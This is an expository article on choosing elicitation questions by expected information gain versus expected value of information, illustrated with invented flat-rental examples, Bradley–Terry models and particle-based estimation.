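# Choosing questions by expected information gain in preference elicitation

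## What is preference elicitation, and why does the next question matter?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or observing choices, usually to make or recommend a decision for them. It has a long history in decision analysis and marketing, and it now matters to designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, products or homes. The respondent is the person whose preferences an adviser or program is trying to learn.

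Suppose an adviser must recommend a flat to a client and has time for five questions. (This example, including the numbers used below, is invented.) Asking whether she would like a lower rent would tell him little, because nearly everyone would say yes. Asking whether she would accept a longer commute in exchange for a quiet street is better, because clients differ on this and the answer rules out many flats. One principled rule is to ask, at each turn, the question whose answer will on average most reduce the adviser's uncertainty about what the client wants, given her answers so far.

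Real housing searches pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used 94,815 property listings from Madrid, which form about 4.5 billion pairs. Their program could show each respondent 25 pairs of homes and ask which home in each pair was better. It then ordered 61% of the pairs among 50 test homes as the respondent did, compared with 54% for a standard method and about half for guessing. The respondents were language models playing personas such as a student, and the program chose its questions by a criterion other than information gain. The figures therefore give an idea of how hard the task is but don't test the rule above.

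### Preference, utility and the kinds of question

A preference is a comparison between options. The client prefers flat A to flat B if she would rather have A. A utility is a number given to each option so that the option she prefers gets the higher number. Most programs don't try to learn a separate utility for every flat. They usually describe each flat by its features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of those features. Each feature's preference weight is a number for how much that feature matters to the client.

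Suppose a quiet street adds 4 points to a flat's score for the client and every ten minutes of commuting subtracts 1. A quiet flat 40 minutes from work then scores 4 − 4 = 0, a noisy flat 10 minutes away scores −1, and she prefers the quiet one. If quiet were worth only 2 points, the scores would be −2 and −1, and she would prefer the noisy one. Once the adviser has learned these few weights, he can score flats the client has never seen. This requires an assumption about how features combine. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use a weighted sum of this kind but acknowledge that it may be too restrictive when the features are plain catalogue properties. For instance, a second bathroom may be worth a lot in a large flat and nothing in a studio.

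An adviser can get at the weights in several ways.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "Would you rather have this flat or that one?" | Which of two options has the higher utility |
| Rating | "How good is this flat, from 1 to 10?" | A rough utility, on the respondent's own scale |
| Ranking | "Put these four flats in order." | Several pairwise choices at once |
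| Trade-off | "How much more rent would you pay for a quiet street?" | The size of one weight relative to another |
| Gamble | "This flat for certain, or a 70% chance of the best one and otherwise the worst?" | The strength of a preference |
| Open question | "What matters to you in a home?" | Features the adviser had not thought of |

Suppose the best flat has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the respondent finds the middle flat as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best flat and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle flat has a utility of 0.7. A pairwise choice could not produce that number because it gives only an order. Gambles are hard to answer, but other kinds of question take effort too. Vendrov and colleagues point out that comparing two complete items with many attributes each is tiring, and impractical over a voice interface, so they also construct questions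 that specify only a few attributes.

Answers of this sort are stated preferences, meaning what a person says they want in words, ratings, rankings or hypothetical choices. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices, with real consequences, imply that they want. The client states her preferences when she answers the adviser's questions and reveals them when she signs a lease on a flat. Most elicitation uses stated preferences. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier observe that most methods ask people to predict how much they would value a hypothetical situation, although they will eventually live with the actual experience.

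### From an answer to a probability

The adviser does not know the client's weights, but he can hold several hypotheses about them, each a complete guess at what she wants. In this example he has two: she is either a quiet-lover, who puts a weight of 4 on a quiet street, or a commuter, who puts a weight of 2 on it. The prior is the probability he gives each hypothesis before she answers. If 30 of his last 100 clients were quiet-lovers and the rest were commuters, a sensible prior is 30% for quiet-lover and 70% for commuter.

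Vendrov and colleagues similarly base their prior on the preferences of earlier users. Without such a record, a designer has to choose a prior some other way, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy. Eichelbeck and colleagues ran their housing program with three different priors. In one, a language model interviewed the simulated respondent and wrote down exact weights, and the program finished at 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. In another, the language model only ranked the features by importance, and the program drew its starting weights at random, with a wider spread for higher-ranked features. That version reached 61%. A single hand-made prior for everyone did about as well, at 60%, probably because it happened to suit most of the personas. The interview evidently produced useful information, and the first version did poorly because it treated that information as exact.

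Next the adviser needs an answer model, which is the probability of each answer given a hypothesis about the respondent (statisticians call it the likelihood). The simplest answer model is that people always pick the option with the higher utility. People are less tidy than that, so a common alternative makes the choice more reliable as the gap in utility grows. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

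$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities. With no gap the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 point gives 73% for the better option and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the example, a quiet-lover picks the quiet flat with probability 73%, and a commuter picks it with probability 27%.

Now the client picks the quiet flat. We use Bayes' rule to revise the prior in light of that answer. We multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this answer under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Among 100 clients, about 22 of the 30 quiet-lovers and about 19 of the 70 commuters would pick the quiet flat. So about 22 of the 41 clients who give this answer are quiet-lovers, and the probability that this client is one rises from 30% to about 54%. The revised probabilities are called the posterior,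 and they serve as the prior for the next question.

With realistic weights there are infinitely many hypotheses, so the exact calculation is intractable. Handa and colleagues instead keep a finite sample of plausible weight vectors, which they call personas. As with two hypotheses, each answer raises the probability of the personas that made it likely.

### Measuring uncertainty

To compare questions the adviser needs a single number for how unsure he is. That number is entropy, and its unit is the bit. Fano (1949), in *The Transmission of Information*, starts from the same unit, a selection between two equally likely choices, and extends it to any number of choices. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely possibilities carry 2 bits and eight carry 3, because each doubling adds one. When the possibilities are not equally likely, entropy is

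$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than half that of the coin, since the adviser can already make a good guess. Certainty has an entropy of zero.

The client's choice of the quiet flat raised the adviser's probability that she is a quiet-lover from 30% to 54%, and the entropy from 0.88 bits to very nearly 1 bit. He learned something but became less sure, because the answer went against what he had expected. Had she picked the noisy flat, the probability would have dropped to about 14% and the entropy to 0.57 bits. He cannot know her answer before he asks, so he can only judge the question by its average effect on entropy over the possible answers.

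The expected information gain of a question is how much its answer should reduce, on average, our uncertainty about the respondent's preferences. To calculate it, we work out how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer, average those amounts weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtract that average from the present uncertainty.

### Eight types of client

To see how much the choice of question can matter, suppose each client either does or doesn't insist on each of three things: a quiet street, a garden, and a short commute. That makes eight types of client. The adviser considers all eight equally likely, and every answer is a reliable yes or no. This example is also constructed, and its assumptions make the adviser's task easier.

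One adviser asks about one point at a time. "Do you insist on a quiet street?" leaves four types whether the answer is yes or no. The garden question then leaves two, and the commute question leaves one, so he always finishes in three questions.

A second adviser describes one type at a time and asks whether that is the client: "Do you want a quiet street and a short commute, and not care about a garden?" If he is lucky he is done after a single question, which happens one time in eight. Usually the answer is no, and seven types remain. He needs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 questions with probability 1/8 each, and 7 questions with probability 2/8, since a seventh "no" also identifies the eighth type. The average is

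$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7+7}{8} = 4.375$$

and the worst case is 7. If both advisers have to stop after five questions, the first has finished with two to spare. The second is still undecided among three types in three cases out of eight.

The gap between halving and asking about types one by one widens quickly as the number of types grows. With 32 types, halving takes five questions, while asking one by one takes about 16.5 on average and up to 31. Eight equally likely types carry 3 bits of uncertainty, and a yes/no answer can remove at most 1 bit on average, so no method can average fewer than the three questions that halving takes.

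A good question divides the probability roughly in half, not necessarily the number of types. If half of all clients were of one type and the other seven types shared the remaining half, "Are you that type?" would be an excellent opening question. The best question also depends on what the respondent has already said. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, gives an example from Twenty Questions, the game of guessing a person or thing from yes/no answers. Once the player knows that the mystery person is a man born in the 20th century, asking whether he was born in the 19th has an expected information gain of zero. Asking whether he was born in Antarctica has a gain of practically zero, because the answer is almost certainly no. Asking whether he is European has a gain of 0.8, because the remaining candidates divide fairly evenly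 between Europeans and non-Europeans.

In the eight-type case, the first adviser could have written down his three questions beforehand and lost nothing, but that is unusual. If clients who insist on a short commute almost never expect a garden, a "yes" about the commute makes the garden question nearly worthless, and the adviser should ask about something else next. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give this as the reason that adapting each step to earlier results usually works better than fixing the whole list in advance.

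### Where the idea comes from

Expected information gain is older than any recommender system. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Claude Shannon's work on information with a prior over the unknown quantity to measure how much we can expect to learn from an experiment. He applied the measure to experimental design in cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he included the idea in a more general theory of design in 1972, and the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with justifying it from decision theory in 1979. Lindley's restriction matters for preference elicitation because an adviser recommending a flat does have to reach a decision.

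In preference elicitation, the question takes the place of the experiment, the answer is its result, and the unknown quantity is what the respondent wants. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) uses expected information gain to choose whom to ask, picking the person whose full ranking of the options is expected to give the most information. Handa and colleagues use the measure to choose pairwise questions about news articles. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses it to choose which preference to ask a new user about. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), the measure also accounts for the chance that the respondent will not answer.

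Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as the match between the answer model and the way the data really arise, and that a rule of thumb may do better when nobody can build an accurate model. With preferences, the model contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. The algorithm in *Preference Construction* (2025) explicitly assumes that the respondent's preferences stay stable throughout the session. Vendrov and colleagues assume that, once her utilities are fixed, her answer to one question does not depend on her answers to the others. In the adviser's office, this means that the client already knew what a quiet street was worth to her when she walked in, that five questions did not change it, and that her answers reflect it, apart from the random slips the answer model allows for. If she worked it out only as she went along, or if she asks for quiet and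 then signs for the flat beside the station, the adviser can end up very sure of something that was never her preference.

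## How is the expected information gain of a question calculated?

The adviser can calculate a question's expected information gain using only his prior and his answer model. He can do this on a pocket calculator if there are only a few hypotheses.

### An example with three types of client

Suppose the adviser sorts clients by what matters most to them: price, quiet or a short commute. Going by past clients, he gives these types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He has time for one question and is considering three. (The types, the questions and all their numbers are fictional.)

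In the rent question, he asks whether she would take a cheap flat on a noisy street over a dear one on a quiet street. In the commute question, he asks whether she would pay more for a shorter commute. In the twin question, he shows her two flats with the same rent, the same noise and the same commute, and asks whether she prefers the one on the left. His answer model gives these chances of a "yes":

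| Type | Prior | Rent question | Commute question | Twin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commute | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Before he asks anything, his entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.485 bits.

Take the rent question. Multiplying each type's prior by its chance of a "yes" gives 0.45 for price, 0.03 for quiet and 0.10 for commute. These add up to 0.58, so he expects a "yes" 58% of the time. Dividing each product by 0.58 gives his posterior after a "yes", which is 0.776, 0.052 and 0.172, with an entropy of 0.942 bits. The same steps for a "no" give 0.119, 0.643 and 0.238, with an entropy of 1.268 bits. The entropy he can expect to be left with is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

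$$0.58 \times 0.942 + 0.42 \times 1.268 = 1.079 \text{ bits}$$

The expected information gain is the difference, 1.485 − 1.079 = 0.406 bits.

In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for a hypothesis about the respondent, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid y, q)$$

This is the respondent-side formula, because both of its entropies measure uncertainty about the respondent.

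### The same number from the answers

The adviser can also reach 0.406 bits without working out a posterior. He starts from the predictive entropy, his uncertainty about which answer he will hear, which is 0.981 bits for a 58/42 split. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if he knew the client's type. A price client says "yes" 90% of the time and a quiet client says "no" 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits in each case. A commute client is equally likely to say either, since neither flat is nearer to her work, and that leaves 1 bit. The weighted average over the types is 0.5 × 0.469 + 0.3 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.575 bits. Subtracting this from the predictive entropy gives 0.981 − 0.575 = 0.406 bits.

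The answer-side formula is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta, q)$$

The two always agree because the adviser's total uncertainty about her type and her answer is the same whichever he learns first. If he learns the type first, that resolves 1.485 bits, and the answer then resolves another 0.575 on average. If he learns the answer first, that resolves 0.981 bits, and the type then resolves another 1.079. Both orders add up to 2.06 bits, so the answer must reduce uncertainty about the type by as much as the type would reduce uncertainty about the answer. This shared amount is called the mutual information of the type and the answer.

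*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on robots that learn how people want them to move, sets out the derivation line by line. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the answer's probability under that hypothesis divided by its overall probability. In the example, a "yes" to the rent question raises the probability of the price type from 0.5 to 0.776, a factor of 1.55. A price client has a 0.9 chance of answering "yes", against 0.58 overall, which is also a factor of 1.55. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over every combination of type and answer gives the gain, whichever way the factor is written.

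Either formula is practical with three types, but the answer-side formula is easier to compute with realistic preferences. The respondent-side formula requires the entropy of a distribution over many preference weights, which is hard to compute and hard to estimate from samples without bias. It also requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Handa and colleagues, for instance, describe each option in a question by two of ten features, which allows 990 pairs of options. With two possible answers to each question, a program using the respondent-side formula would have to compute 1,980 hypothetical posteriors before asking its first question. The answer-side formula requires only the current posterior and the entropies of yes/no answers.

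Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied the answer-side formula to pairwise preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The unknown in their model is an entire utility function, which can take any smooth shape, rather than a fixed list of weights, so the respondent-side entropy isn't well defined. The answer-side formula still applies because each answer is a choice between two options. They named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because a question scores well when the hypotheses lead to confident but conflicting predictions. On three sets of preference data, questions chosen this way led to accurate predictions sooner than random ones.

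### Why the least predictable answer can be worthless

It is tempting to stop at predictive entropy and ask whatever question has the most uncertain answer. Here are all three of the adviser's questions:

| Question | Predictive entropy | Average entropy once he knows the type | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.981 | 0.575 | 0.406 |
| Commute | 0.958 | 0.628 | 0.330 |
| Twin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

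The twin question has the least predictable answer of the three, but its gain is zero. Every type of client is equally likely to pick either of two identical flats, so the answer can't change the adviser's probabilities. He should ask the rent question.

Volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, can favor a question that provides no information. Under this rule, a robot picks the question expected to remove the most probability from its hypotheses before it rescales them. When the two options are identical, each hypothesis loses half its probability whatever the person answers. That is the most any two-option question can remove, but every hypothesis loses the same share, so rescaling restores the original probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same option twice is an optimal question under this rule. They say the rule works in practice only because the search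 for the best question tends to get stuck at one that scores lower.

A question that rules out half the possibilities is of little use if its options are too similar to distinguish. Suppose a robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate and treats all speeds up to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It could halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. In simulations on four robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain learned the simulated person's preferences faster than volume removal did.

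A clear question can also have high predictive entropy but low expected information gain if its answer reveals little about the target. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *BED-LLM* with made-up figures for a game of Twenty Questions. The question "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits. Someone who already knew who the mystery person was would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average, so the expected information gain is 0.01 bits.

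Predictive entropy alone is enough to choose a question when the second term of the answer-side formula is the same for every question. Halving worked for the eight types of client earlier because their answers were always reliable, which made that term zero. Statisticians had used predictive entropy alone as a shortcut for experiments with constant measurement noise before Houlsby and colleagues tested it on problems where the noise varies. In their classification tests, it did poorly on data with a patch of unreliable labels but matched the full formula on data without noise and on many real data sets. The shortcut is poorly suited to preference questions, because people answer less reliably the closer the options are, and an adviser who looks for an even split will find close options.

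### Average gains and single answers

Suppose the client says "yes" to the rent question and the adviser then asks the commute question. His probabilities are now 0.776 for price, 0.052 for quiet and 0.172 for commute, so he expects a "no". If she says "no", the probability of the price type rises to 0.942 and his entropy drops from 0.942 to 0.376 bits. (The two figures of 0.942 match by coincidence.) But if she says she would pay more for a shorter commute, his probabilities become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and his entropy rises to 1.295 bits. Entropy also rose after the unexpected answer in the earlier example with two types.

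Even so, the question was worth asking, because a "yes" had a probability of only 0.26 and the average gain over both answers is 0.328 bits. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) traces this to Lindley's original paper, which says that a surprising result can leave us less certain than before, but that "any experiment is informative, on the average", provided that different hypotheses give the results different probabilities. The two quantities can be confused because "information gain" is used both for the change after a single answer, which can be negative, and for the average over answers, which can't.

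One way to see why the average can't be negative is to measure how far an answer moves the adviser's probabilities instead of how much it narrows them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each hypothesis we take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero if nothing moved and positive otherwise. For the commute question the two measures compare as follows, in bits:

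| Answer | Probability | Fall in entropy | Movement of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.26 | −0.353 | 0.763 |
| No | 0.74 | 0.566 | 0.176 |
| Average | | 0.328 | 0.328 |

The rows differ, but the averages always agree. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) prove this in *Causal Preference Elicitation* for a program that asks experts which variables cause which. Since no single movement is negative, the average can't be either. The table also shows that a "yes" would leave the adviser more confused but change his mind most.

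These results all hold under the adviser's own probabilities. Gureckis distinguishes the gain we expect given our beliefs from the gain we actually obtain, which can be negative even on average if those beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose this client is a commute type. She will say "yes" to the commute question with probability 0.9, not the adviser's 0.26, and over many clients like her the question would raise the adviser's entropy by an average of 0.26 bits.

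A "yes" leaves the adviser less sure but closer to the truth, since the probability of her true type rises from 0.17 to 0.60. The bad case is the one time in ten when she says "no" by mistake. His entropy then falls to 0.376 bits, which looks like excellent progress, but the probability of her true type drops to 0.02. This can happen because entropy measures how concentrated his beliefs are, not whether they are right.

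### How the gain depends on the prior and the answer model

The expected gain depends on both the question and the adviser's beliefs, so two advisers can correctly rank the same questions differently. Suppose a second adviser works near a business district, where half the clients are commute types and only a fifth are price types. At the start of the interview, his prior is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The rent question then has an expected gain of 0.261 bits and the commute question 0.330, so he should ask about the commute first.

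The answer model matters at least as much. With the original prior, if price and quiet clients follow their type on the rent question only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the gain falls from 0.406 to 0.090 bits. The predictive entropy rises only slightly, to 0.995 bits, so an adviser who looked only at that would miss this drop. An adviser who assumes 90% when the true rate is 70% will also draw too strong a conclusion from each answer.

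Two sets of simulations suggest that such errors may not matter much in practice. Bonilla and colleagues kept their answer model fixed while the simulated experts departed from it by being much noisier than assumed, leaning towards one answer, or being more reliable on some questions than on others. Choosing by information gain still did as well as or better than choosing at random or by uncertainty alone. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues generated answers with one kind of noise and interpreted them as if they had another, and their methods still outperformed earlier ones. But in both cases the simulated respondent had a definite preference or belief, and the answers still carried information about it, so neither test covers a person whose preference changes with the wording of the question.

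The gain also does not depend on which flats are on the market, unlike the expected value of information, which measures how much an answer improves the final recommendation.

### The Bradley–Terry model with preference weights

In the example the adviser simply wrote down that price clients say "yes" 90% of the time. For thousands of possible pairs of flats he needs a rule that produces these chances, such as the Bradley–Terry model from earlier, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the model becomes

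$$P(\text{A over B} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

where $w_k$ is the respondent's weight on feature $k$, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the amounts of that feature in the two options. A hypothesis about the respondent is now a full set of weights.

The formula includes only the differences between the flats. If both have a garden, the garden term is zero, and the adviser can learn nothing from her choice about how much she values one. To learn about a feature, he has to offer her flats that differ in that feature.

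The weights also reflect how consistently the respondent chooses, with larger weights describing a more decisive person. If we double every weight, her ranking of flats stays the same, but a gap of 1 between two flats becomes a gap of 2, and her chance of picking the better one rises from 73% to 88%. Bıyık and colleagues note that a designer can separate her preferences from her consistency by adding a parameter for how noisy her choices are, and can learn it along with the weights.

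The curve can take other forms. Houlsby and colleagues build theirs from the normal distribution, which gives a similar S-shape. Bıyık and colleagues also add a third answer to the model, "about equal", which becomes more likely as the gap shrinks. A respondent who can't choose can then say so, rather than being forced to guess and having the guess recorded as a preference.

### Estimating the gain from sampled hypotheses

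Expected information gain cannot be calculated exactly when the weights can take any value, as they normally can. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TestBED*, a software toolkit for choosing experiments, describe expected information gain as the most common objective in the field and note that it depends on the overall probability of the data, which is typically intractable.

The standard remedy is a finite sample of hypotheses, such as the personas of Handa and colleagues. Statisticians call each sampled set of weights a particle. The calculation runs as follows:

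1. Draw a large number of particles from the prior.
2. For a candidate question, use the Bradley–Terry formula to find the chance that a respondent with each particle's weights would pick A.
3. Average those chances and take the entropy of the average. This estimates the predictive entropy.
4. Take the entropy of each particle's own chance and average the entropies.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.
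6. Repeat for the other candidates with the same particles, and ask the question with the highest score.

This example calculation uses four invented particles, though real use needs far more (Bonilla and colleagues used 500 in one test). Flat A is on a quiet street 40 minutes from work, and flat B is on a noisy street 10 minutes away.

| Weight on quiet | Points lost per ten minutes | Utility of A minus B | Chance of picking A | Entropy of the choice |
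|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Average | | | 0.52 | 0.62 |

An average chance of 0.52 has an entropy of almost 1 bit, so the estimated gain is 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38 bits. If the two flats are instead equally quiet but one is ten minutes nearer to work, the four particles' chances of picking the nearer flat are 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. All four favour the same flat, and the gain is only 0.02 bits.

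After the client answers, the program updates the particles' probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the client picks flat A, the four particles go from 25% each to 35%, 13%, 46% and 6%. The program then evaluates the next question in the same way, except that it weights the averages in steps 3 and 4 by the updated probabilities.

After several answers, a few particles hold nearly all the probability. Bonilla and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the particles' squared shares of the probability. In the example, it falls from 4 to 2.8 after one answer. When it drops below a threshold, their program draws a new set of particles in proportion to the old shares. Since this produces duplicates, the program then makes small random changes to the copies and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the posterior. Handa and colleagues more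 simply fit a normal distribution to the reweighted personas after every answer and draw new ones from it. This keeps the sample varied, but a single normal distribution can't represent a client who is probably one of two quite different types.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the kind of answer. With a short list of possible answers, the program can use the same set of particles for all of them, and *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that the average squared error then falls in inverse proportion to the number of particles. If the answer can be any number, as when the adviser asks how much more rent she would pay for a quiet street, the program can't go through the answers one by one. The basic method simulates answers and, for each one, draws another batch of particles to estimate that answer's overall probability. If those batches stay the same size, the estimate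 settles on a wrong value however many answers the program simulates.

To cut the typical error to a tenth, a program needs 100 times as much computation with a short list of answers, and about 1,000 times as much with the nested method, even if it divides the work in the best way. This is a reason to use pairwise choices and other closed questions, apart from how easy they are to answer. Choudhury and colleagues use a language model both to get answer probabilities and to propose multiple-choice questions.

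Even a quick calculation becomes slow when a program repeats it for millions of pairs of flats. Canal and colleagues therefore look for features that high-gain questions have in common. In their model, the respondent's ideal item is a point in a space of items, and she tends to choose whichever option is nearer to it. Their quickest method favours pairs whose items are equally far from the current best estimate of her ideal and differ along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. For example, if the adviser has a fair idea of what quiet is worth to her but little idea about commuting, he should show her two flats that he expects her to like about equally and that differ mainly in the commute.

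The even balance keeps the predictive entropy high, and the choice of direction makes the answer depend on something the questioner doesn't yet know. In simulated 40-question searches over a collection of foods, this method did about as well as calculating the information gain itself.

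## Is the most informative next question the best one to ask?

The most informative next question is not always the best one to ask. The adviser can learn a lot about the client from an answer that doesn't affect which flat he should recommend. And because the rule evaluates questions only one step ahead, it can pass over questions from which he would learn nothing separately but a lot together.

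### Answers that don't affect the decision

Suppose the adviser has two flats to offer, one on a noisy street and one on a quiet street. Neither has a garden. He gives the client a probability of 0.5 of liking gardens and, independently, a probability of 0.2 of being sensitive to noise. The noisy flat is large, so it is worth 8 to a client who doesn't mind noise, but it is worth 0 to one who does. The quiet flat is worth 6 to everyone. He has time for one question, and the client will answer it reliably. (This example and the other worked examples in this section are constructed.)

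Asking whether she likes gardens has an expected information gain of 1 bit, and asking whether noise bothers her has 0.722 bits. If he chooses by expected information gain, he will ask about gardens and waste his question, because he has no garden to offer.

The value of the noise question is the expected utility it adds to his recommendation. Without it, he recommends the noisy flat, because its expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 beats the quiet flat's 6. If he asks, he recommends the noisy flat to the 80% of clients who don't mind noise and the quiet flat to the 20% who do. The expected utility is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, so the question is worth 7.6 − 6.4 = 1.2.

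This difference is the expected value of information, the average improvement in the final decision, measured in utility, that we can expect a question to bring. To write it as a formula, we can adapt the notation of Vendrov and colleagues. Let $P$ stand for the adviser's current beliefs and $\text{EU}^*(P)$ for the expected utility of the best recommendation he can make with them. If $P_y$ stands for his beliefs after the answer $y$, then

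$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, \text{EU}^*(P_y) - \text{EU}^*(P)$$

In the example, the first term is 7.6 and the second is 6.4. For the garden question, both terms are 6.4, so its value is zero.

A question's value is never negative by the adviser's own probabilities, since he can always ignore the answer. It is zero whenever he would recommend the same flat whatever she said, and this can happen even with a relevant question. Suppose the quiet flat has a utility of only 5 and the client's answer about noise is right only 70% of the time. If she says that noise bothers her, the probability that she is sensitive rises from 0.2 to 0.37. The noisy flat's expected utility is then 5.05, so he still recommends it. The question therefore has no value, although its expected information gain is 0.077 bits.

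Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used the value of information to choose questions for pregnant women who were deciding about prenatal tests. Their program offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble, to find out whether the outcome is worth more or less than some cut-off. They prove that, for any one outcome, the most valuable cut-off is a point at which two courses of action are equally good.

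The same reasoning applies to flats. Suppose the adviser knows that the quiet flat is worth 6 to the client but thinks the noisy one could be worth anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. Asking whether the noisy flat is worth more than 5 splits the range in half and gains 1 bit. Asking whether it is worth more than 6 gains only 0.971 bits, but 6 is the value above which he should recommend the noisy flat instead of the quiet one. The first question raises the expected value of the flat he recommends by 0.75, and the second raises it by 0.8.

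### Aiming the information at the best option

A defender of information gain can reply that the adviser measured the wrong uncertainty, because he only needs to know which flat is best for the client. In the first example, the best flat is the noisy one with probability 0.8 and the quiet one with probability 0.2, so his uncertainty about it is 0.722 bits. The noise question removes all of this uncertainty, while the garden question removes none. If he measures information gain about the best flat, he therefore chooses the same question as he would using the value of information.

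The two criteria can still disagree when a question reveals which flat is best but that flat is only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose the noisy building has two flats to let, one facing east and one facing west. A client who doesn't mind noise values the flat facing her preferred direction at 8 and the other at 7.9. Half of all clients prefer east and half prefer west. Everything else is as before.

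| Question | Gain about all her preferences (bits) | Gain about the best flat (bits) | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| East or west | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1.2 |

Even when he measures information gain only about which flat is best, the question about east and west still scores higher, because a mistake that loses 0.1 points counts the same as one that loses 6. Restricting the measure this way therefore rules out irrelevant questions, but it doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would lose.

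*A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes another way to focus on the top of the ranking. To find someone's favourite, the program compares the option currently estimated to be best with each rival. For each pair, it divides the expected gap in utility by the standard deviation of that gap. A low ratio means that the estimate of which option is better could easily be wrong, so the program looks for the question that will most increase the lowest ratio.

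Suppose flat A leads flat B by 2 points and flat C by half a point, and each gap has a standard deviation of 1. The program then looks for a question that will separate A from C. This avoids wasting questions on flats that are unlikely to be the best, but like information gain about the best flat, it ignores how bad a mistake would be.

The value of information suits an adviser who faces one known decision and can put a number on how much better one option is than another. Information about the client's whole set of preferences suits an adviser who will use it for many decisions he can't yet foresee. If she remains his client for years, a flat with a garden may well come up, and the answer to the garden question will then be useful. *Preference Construction*, for instance, aims to capture a person's preferences comprehensively, and its tests measure the remaining uncertainty about the whole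 ranking. If the adviser has a rough idea of which flats will come on the market, he can instead calculate a question's value for each of the future decisions he expects and average the results.

### Why the value of information is costly to compute

With the answer-side formula, a program can calculate the information gain without considering any recommendation. Calculating the value of information takes more work because the program has to find the item it would recommend after each possible answer to each candidate question, which normally means going through the whole catalogue. When Vendrov and colleagues tried this with 1,682 films, which form about 1.4 million pairs, an exhaustive search took more than a day.

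The faster method starts with imaginary films. The program describes each film as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers little by little in whichever direction raises the value of the question, a procedure called gradient ascent. This produces a good question about two films that probably don't exist. The program then works out which real film it would recommend after each of the two answers and asks the respondent to choose between those.

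This last step relies on a theorem that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier published in 2010. If people always choose the option they prefer, replacing the items in a question with the items the program would recommend after each answer never lowers the question's value. If people sometimes make mistakes, the value can fall, but only by a limited amount. In the first flat example, the adviser would replace "Does noise bother you?" with an equally valuable question, "Would you rather have the noisy flat or the quiet one?"

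The method's main advantage is speed. With a million books and five offered per question, it took about 3 seconds to produce a question, and a simpler version took 1 second. A method that builds the question one book at a time took almost 18 seconds.

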